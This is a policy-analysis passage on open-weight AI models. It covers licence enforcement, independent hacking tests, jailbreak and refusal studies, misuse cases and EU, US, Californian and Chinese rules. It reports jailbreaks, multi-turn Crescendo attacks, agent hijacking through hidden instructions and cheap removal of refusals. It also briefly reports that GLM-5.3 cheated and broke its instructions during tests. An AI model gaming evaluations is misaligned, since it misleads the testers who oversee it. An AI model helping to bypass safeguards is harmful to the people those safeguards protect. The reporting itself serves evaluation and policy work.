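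The table suggests that developers have come to rely less on written bans. Google and DeepSeek both dropped theirs when they adopted standard licences. The extra clauses in the Devstral 2 and Kimi K2 licences concern revenue and attribution, and don't restrict what the models are used for. By contrast, Meta attached both a use policy and a revenue limit to Muse Spark Open, but neither to Muse Glimmer. A large model is riskier than a small one, which could justify the use policy. It is also worth more to companies that sell hosted access, which better explains the revenue limit.

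### Compliance and enforcement

Companies often ignore even the easiest conditions. Lambert says almost no one complies with rules such as displaying "Built with Llama". In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a widely used programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only because a user happened to notice Kimi's name in a technical identifier. Moonshot's standard licence requires products above a certain revenue to display the model's name, and Cursor's annual revenue, reportedly more than $2 billion, was far above that limit. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, so the case may not have been a breach.

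Licence conditions also disappear as people pass models on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's developers removed restrictive clauses by applying a permissive licence of their own. Much of this is probably carelessness, but someone who gets the model through such a project may never see the list of banned uses.

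Serious misuse can be hard to stop even when the developer knows about it. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. But Meta couldn't take the model back, and suing a foreign military in an American court was unlikely to change anything.

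Developers have had more success getting websites to remove material than getting users to stop sharing it. After the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which took down a program for downloading the weights, but people went on sharing the files by torrent. When an employee of an early customer leaked a Mistral model in 2024, Arthur Mensch suggested on its Hugging Face page that the person who had posted it might consider giving credit, and did not demand its removal.

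What a developer can demand in court is also modest compared with the harm that use policies describe. A licence that Meta wrote for a set of chemistry models is typical: after a breach, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files and stop using them. California courts handle any dispute. To enforce such a clause, the developer must:

- learn about the misuse, which may happen on an offline computer;
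- show that the user ran its model and not a similar one, perhaps after heavy fine-tuning;
- identify the user and bring them before a court;
- persuade the court that the licence binds them.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because a computer calculates the numbers and copyright usually requires a human author. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who never accepted the terms. Muse Spark Open is gated on Hugging Face, according to the data-search company Mixpeek, which gives Meta a record of acceptance like the one from its Llama form, but someone who gets a copy from a friend hasn't accepted the terms. Lambert calls the Muse licence unproven in court and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

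Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, using the model counts as agreeing to the policy. The Llama 4 version also gives an email address where the public can report violations. Such reports may catch a company that advertises a forbidden service, but there is nobody to report an anonymous attacker who works alone. Someone willing to risk prison for making a weapon is also unlikely to be deterred by the loss of a software licence.

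Use bans therefore have most effect on identifiable organisations that have legal departments and something to lose. The most useful of these to reach are companies that host open models for thousands of customers, because they can monitor requests and close accounts. If the Muse licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement, Meta could make companion classifiers or misuse reports a condition of that agreement. A clause written to protect revenue would then do more for safety than the list of banned uses, though Meta has not announced any such condition.

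## What independent testers found after release

Outside testers have found things about several open-weight models that the developers never published. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have concentrated on hacking and tested mostly Chinese models, so their results are a poor basis for comparing Chinese open models with Western ones.

### How well open models can hack

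Independent testers examined Z.ai's GLM-5.3 particularly closely in the autumn of 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai had warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Later tests confirmed the model's ability but found the controls weak.

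In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and offered it only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on two hacking tests. ExploitBench uses known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 turned them into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The second test has 100 tasks based on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on this test.

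These differences are too small to show which model is better. On ExploitBench the gap was 1.5 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points even if all the attempts were independent. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is more convincing, because a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks less than 2% of the time (0.96^100). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

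An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and used them together in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is stronger evidence of practical danger than a benchmark score, although it is one case and the researcher was an expert.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 could succeed at multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions. Such cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so testers have to check how it reached each answer.

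Open models had been noticeably weaker two months earlier. In July, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached 32% of the available milestones on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the last milestone, running any code it chose, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

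The institutes also gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the success shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly protected network once someone has given it initial access.

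The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They could have tested more thoroughly with the weights, but only testing before release could affect the decision to release them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

### What developers had left out

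Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment 31 days later. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so users had to wait for that assessment to get basic safety information.

| Test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
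| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions no developer could have seen. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public programming test and 19 on the private one. Other researchers have also found that open models trail by more on private tests than on public ones.

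CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters for the capability tests to keep refusals from hiding what those models could do. But it did not remove the refusals trained into any model, so its figures for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the weights. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, though it published enough detail for others to repeat its public tests.

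Some results were better than Z.ai's silence might have suggested. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working for someone else follows them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models. In September 2025, CAISI had found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on American models to follow such instructions.

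CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. AISI tested the DeepSeek model alongside GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the four-to-seven-month lag described earlier. AISI also found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could pay for about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running the weights privately could be quite different.

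### Why testers disagree about refusals

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both research and weapons. The Next Web reports that SaferAI judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these areas. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, so SaferAI must have based its comparison of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 in hacking partly on other evidence.

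CAISI's findings appear consistent with this result, although GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests. Those requests were written to state a harmful or unauthorised purpose, and the model still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without an openly malicious purpose. The model had apparently learned to object to declared bad intentions, and an attacker can leave those out.

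GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

Other open models behaved similarly. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that required working out how a program works without its source code. AISI got around the refusals by asking again a few times.

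GLM-5.3's safeguards were still easy to bypass after the two-week delay before its release. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. A closed service can also have filters that a downloaded model lacks, so the test fairly reflects what attackers face but is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model. According to Vonk, removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200.

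Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Refusals over a long conversation

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), published by Cisco in November 2025, compared open models from eight developers. Cisco sent each model 1,024 single prompts meant to produce forbidden content, and ran longer conversations in which another model played the attacker, using the gradual Crescendo attack and others. A separate model judged whether each attack had worked.

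| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral, Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

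The average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but by its figures it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. A developer that reports only single-prompt tests makes its model look much safer to users than it is.

Cisco attributes much of the difference between models to their developers' priorities. This fits Mistral, which had warned that Large 2 had no moderation mechanism, and Meta, which leaves much of the tailoring of safeguards to the companies that use its models. It is less convincing for Google. Cisco tested a very small Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, which may have resisted the longer attacks partly because it is bad at following a complicated conversation. It ranked only fifth at resisting single-prompt attacks. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about larger Gemma models and no evidence about Gemma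 4.

OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss-20b withstood between 96% and 98.2% of the jailbreaks in its tests. Cisco calls its own results close to these, which is roughly true for single prompts, but almost 40% of the attacks worked in longer conversations. OpenAI's figures were probably accurate for what it measured, but a company planning to build a chatbot needed the figure for longer conversations.

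Cisco sells the product that ran the tests and defences against the attacks, and it recommends that companies buy such protection. It also warns that its judge model may have made mistakes and that repeated tests might give different results. The attacks covered 102 kinds of failure, some much less serious than help with a weapon. But these limitations probably don't account for such a large increase across eight models, and Moonshot had already found the same weakness in Kimi K2 with its own gradual attacks.

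### Known cases of misuse

The tests above measure what people could do with open models, but there is much less evidence of what people have done with them. The clearest large-scale harm comes from image models, which people have altered to make sexual images of children. The documented cases involving language models are fewer and more ambiguous.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder model and ran the commands it got back, which collected documents and details about the victim's computer. The attackers used a copy of the model hosted on Hugging Face, which could in principle have noticed them and cut them off. This was real misuse of an open model, but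 the model may have added very little, because the commands were simple enough that a competent programmer could have written them in advance.

In a second case, in August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its code. OpenAI had released the model three weeks earlier. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built the program as an academic prototype, so it was not criminal misuse. It still demonstrated that someone could run such an attack with a private copy of the model.

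### Defensive use

The best-known case of an open-weight model being used for defense came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running on closed models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to fight the intrusion after a commercial closed model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

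Hugging Face benefited from the same lack of refusals that worried SaferAI. Defenders trying to contain a break-in may need to analyse malicious code and work out what the intruder could do next, and a model can't reliably tell their requests from an attacker's. The developer of a closed model can reduce this problem by giving known security teams a less restricted version, but a team responding to a break-in may not have that access yet.

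Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each is partly right, since a large technology company with skilled staff can start using a new model within hours, as Hugging Face did, but most organisations depend on software makers to fix flaws for them. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, and one incident doesn't show how it would have fared with a different tool.

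Companies that sell security software have found GLM-5.2 useful for routine defence too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a Semgrep test of how well AI tools find a common flaw that lets one website user open another's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own specialised tool scored between 53% and 61%. In a test by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Graphistry's product running on Claude Opus solved 35. The companies had reason to favour their own products, but the results suggest that good software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

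### Why harm is hard to trace to a release

To blame a harm on a release, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used that model and would have done less damage without it. It is difficult to show that the attacker used the model because the developer has no record of how a private copy is used, and investigators can seldom tell which model wrote a finished piece of malware or a phishing email. LameHug was unusual because the program contained the name of the model it called.

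The second part is harder because someone who used GLM-5.2 could perhaps have used Kimi K3, a jailbroken closed model or a hired programmer instead, and investigators can't rerun the attack without the model. They could compare the number of attacks before and after a release, but chance variation would hide a modest effect. Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks in one year and a new model adds 50 in the next. Even if nothing else changed, the difference between two such counts would vary by about 45 (√2,000) through chance alone. In practice, the number of attackers, the quality of defences and the other available tools also change.

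There have been hardly any incidents involving biological or chemical weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that it is still quite uncertain how much AI raises the real risk, because people face practical barriers to producing such weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

The lack of proven harm is therefore weak evidence that past releases were safe. It would be stronger if someone systematically recorded which models attackers use. The benefits are also hard to prove, because nobody can count the attacks that defenders prevented with an open model. Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, which is why the debate relies on them so heavily, but they can't measure how many people will try to cause harm.

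### What a developer can do about a fault

A developer that learns of a fault after release still has several options, none of which reaches every copy.

| Response | Whom it helps | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish corrected weights | Users who update | Attackers, and products nobody maintains |
| Fix the developer's hosted version | Its own customers | Everyone who runs a copy |
| Ask hosting companies to add filters or replace the model | Customers of hosts that agree | Private users |
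| Remove the download page | Nobody directly, but it slows new users | Anyone with a copy or another source |
| Warn the makers of vulnerable software | Their users, including people who never use AI | Users who don't install the fix |

The value of a corrected version depends on whom the fault harms. If a model is easy to hijack, the person running it is harmed and so has good reason to install the new version. The developer can publish a warning and make the update easy, much as software companies do. Companies that have fine-tuned the old weights still have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, or merge their earlier changes into them and test the result.

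If a model helps attackers too readily, they have no reason to install a corrected version. A GLM-5.3 with stronger refusals would protect schools and businesses from casual misuse, but an attacker would keep the August version. The same is true of a model that turns out to provide too much information about weapons. Removing the download page quickly might still help if few people have copied the files, but a popular model is likely to be copied widely very soon after release.

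In such cases, the developer can do more good by helping potential victims than by changing the model. It can use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, report them privately, and give hospitals and other likely targets specific advice. This works better when defenders start before the release. Anthropic gave trusted defenders Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 came out, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. But users remain exposed to a flaw until the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix, and some systems go years without an update.

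The developer can also change how it releases the next model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings. For GLM-5.3, it brought in vetted security partners and delayed the weights by two weeks. The criticism may have influenced that decision, although the new model's greater ability was reason enough. Z.ai improved its procedure, but Anthropic still got past the safeguards easily, which suggests that Z.ai either didn't find their weaknesses during the delay or released the weights without fixing them.

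## Laws and government reviews that apply to open weights

A government that wants to influence an open-weight release has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The European Union has binding rules for developers of capable models. The US federal government offers only a voluntary review, and officials left open models out when they presented it in August 2026. California, however, requires some developers to publish safety information. China has issued mostly advisory guidance on open models, but it has also proposed export controls that could require a licence before release.

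### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A developer that posts such a model's weights for Europeans to download has placed it on the EU market, even if the developer is American or Chinese and charges nothing.

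The developer then has four main duties:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The other two duties still apply, because people can't reliably work out from the weights what the developer trained the model on.

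None of the four duties requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. For most open models, EU law therefore adds paperwork but has little effect on whether the developer can publish the weights.

The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it allows only research, excludes companies with too many users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Developers may still ask for attribution and ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 qualify because they have Apache licences. Llama 3.1 doesn't, because of its limit of 700 million monthly users. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't either, because its revenue limit means some companies need a separate agreement to use it, although the guidelines don't specifically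 mention revenue.

This weakens a point in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026), which describes Meta's decision to open Muse Spark and keep Muse Wonder closed as the kind of split that the exemption rewards. Constantin's earlier article, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026), said that publishing Muse Wonder's weights would determine how Meta files that model in Europe. Publication would make a difference only if the licence qualified and the model did not carry systemic risk. Even then, Meta would avoid only some documentation, which is little work for a company of its size.

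### Where the exemption ends

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. Making a model easier for outsiders to inspect does not make it less dangerous. EU lawmakers also noted in the Act that safety measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release.

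The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark scores and the number of business users in the EU. A developer of freely downloadable weights may not know how many users it has.

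A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of weights it uses per token, times the number of training tokens. The two models below show that this estimate can be a poor guide to a model's ability.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
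| DeepSeek, V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, yet V3 took less than a tenth as much computing to train, which put it well below the threshold. As training methods improve, more dangerous models could fall below it. The Commission can designate them individually and can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

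A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but can publish it without waiting for the Commission's approval.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that would be about $6 billion. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. That deadline covers DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the rules took effect.

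### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security covers only those with systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a risk framework and decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. In limited circumstances, it can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report.

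Two of the Code's provisions matter especially for open weights. The first requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. A developer that relied on refusals that a few dozen training steps can remove would have trouble showing this for a dangerous model. The second requires protection against theft, but it applies only until the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download them after that.

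The AI Office sees the full report, but the public gets at most a summary. Mistral signed the Code, so it may have told regulators more about the outside tests of Mistral Large 4 than it has published.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were also among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the main Chinese developers appeared on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them.

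### The US federal review

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. It proposed that the government monitor open weights by collecting evidence on their risks, and be ready to act if those risks grew.

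The Trump administration has been more openly supportive. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has a section that encourages open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. The order covers no other danger, so a model that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence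 for publishing or distributing models.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. It also includes a provision that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) also reported the exemption for open models, each citing unnamed sources.

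Developers of closed models may feel pressure to take part in the review even though it is voluntary. In the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip, especially if someone later raises a safety concern. The article's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, but said Meta might not have to.

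Open-weight developers could gain from the exemption because they avoid a possible month's delay. But Fortune (2026) reports that some people think it could hurt them, since customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption also means that the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open models that most worry US officials. Covering them would have made little difference, because a voluntary American review depends on the developer's cooperation. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3.

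The exemption is harder to justify for American models, because a review can keep the weights private only if it happens before release. A company could also submit a model as closed and publish the weights months later, even though the government had tested it only on the assumption that the developer would keep control.

The administration may have had similar doubts. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that reach frontier-level ability.

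The administration does not appear to have announced that change by 5 December 2026, so the exemption is the last reported position. Officials may have changed the framework privately, because they have never published it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret. The day before, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company planning an open release may therefore not know whether the government wants to see its model.

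### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

When such a developer releases a model above the threshold, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish a risk framework and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the role of any outside evaluators. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model can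 be.

SB 53 can make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer covered by the law may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could weaken its framework before an open release, but it would have to disclose the change.

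New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Federal action may override these state laws. The June order followed one from December 2025 on overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Another law firm, Pillsbury, describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed the draft.

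### Chinese guidance and export controls

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company such as DeepSeek must register its chatbot and test it for forbidden content, including political subversion and discrimination. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public as a service. A developer that only posts weights for others to run therefore seems to be exempt, although most of the main Chinese developers also run hosted services.

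TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued guidance on open models. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. The guidance is advisory and doesn't name a test result that should stop a release. Developers have had some freedom to ignore it. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek released R1, under an MIT licence with no prohibited uses.

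On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not giving foreign users access to them through a website or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

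The exemption clearly covers copies of models whose weights are already public. It may not cover a new model, whose weights are not public until the developer releases them. If posting those weights on a foreign site such as Hugging Face counts as an export, the developer might need a simplified licence first. The ministry would then have a power over open releases that the American order expressly rules out.

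No final list appears to exist as of 5 December. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft came out. It does not seem to have said whether it registered the release or thought it had to.

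### The rules applied to Muse Spark Open

Whether a model crosses the EU's threshold can depend on figures that its developer is able to keep private. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, for example, gives neither the number of training tokens nor the total computing used. According to Meta, the model uses 42 billion of its weights for each token. By the estimate used above, it would cross the threshold if Meta trained it on more than about 40 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 billion)). That amount is plausible, since Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Reinforcement learning would add more operations.

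The model is probably below California's threshold, because crossing it would take training on about 400 trillion tokens or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

| Rule | Does it apply to Muse Spark Open? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright policy and training summary | Yes, if Meta offers the model in the EU | Whether the licence excludes the EU, as Llama 4's does; published accounts mention no exclusion |
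| EU technical documentation | Probably | Whether the Commission accepts the licence as open-source |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Unclear | Training computation, or a decision by the Commission |
| US federal review | No, under the August framework | The current text, which is secret |
| California report on the model | Probably not | Training computation |
| California framework duties | Unclear | Whether Meta has trained any model with more than 10^26 operations |
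| Chinese export controls | No, since Meta would not be exporting it from China | Nothing further |

Meta's duties under EU law depend most on whether Muse Spark Open is above the systemic-risk threshold. If it is, Meta had to assess and reduce the model's risks before publishing the weights, whether or not it signed the Code. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, EU law did not require that assessment or Meta's safety tests.

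The public training summary is unlikely to settle the question, because the EU's form requires only a range for the amount of text. In the summary for its image generator Muse Image, Meta (2026) chose 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The next range is "more than 10 trillion", which would include models on both sides of the 40-trillion mark.

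## Safety, competition and cost as reasons for releasing or withholding

Developers usually explain their release decisions in terms of safety, fairness or their customers' needs, and talk less about money and rivals. The reasons they give may be sincere without having decided the matter. One way to check is to compare the releases we would expect if each reason were decisive with what the developers did.

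### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Developers withhold or delay a model when tests are bad or unfinished | Llama 2 34B; the July 2025 delay of gpt-oss; GLM-5.3's two-week delay | Muse Spark Open, whose predecessor Meta had rated high-risk before safeguards |
| Competition | Developers that trail publish weights to win users, and leaders don't | Llama; DeepSeek-R1; gpt-oss, which followed R1 | The first Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed while trailing |
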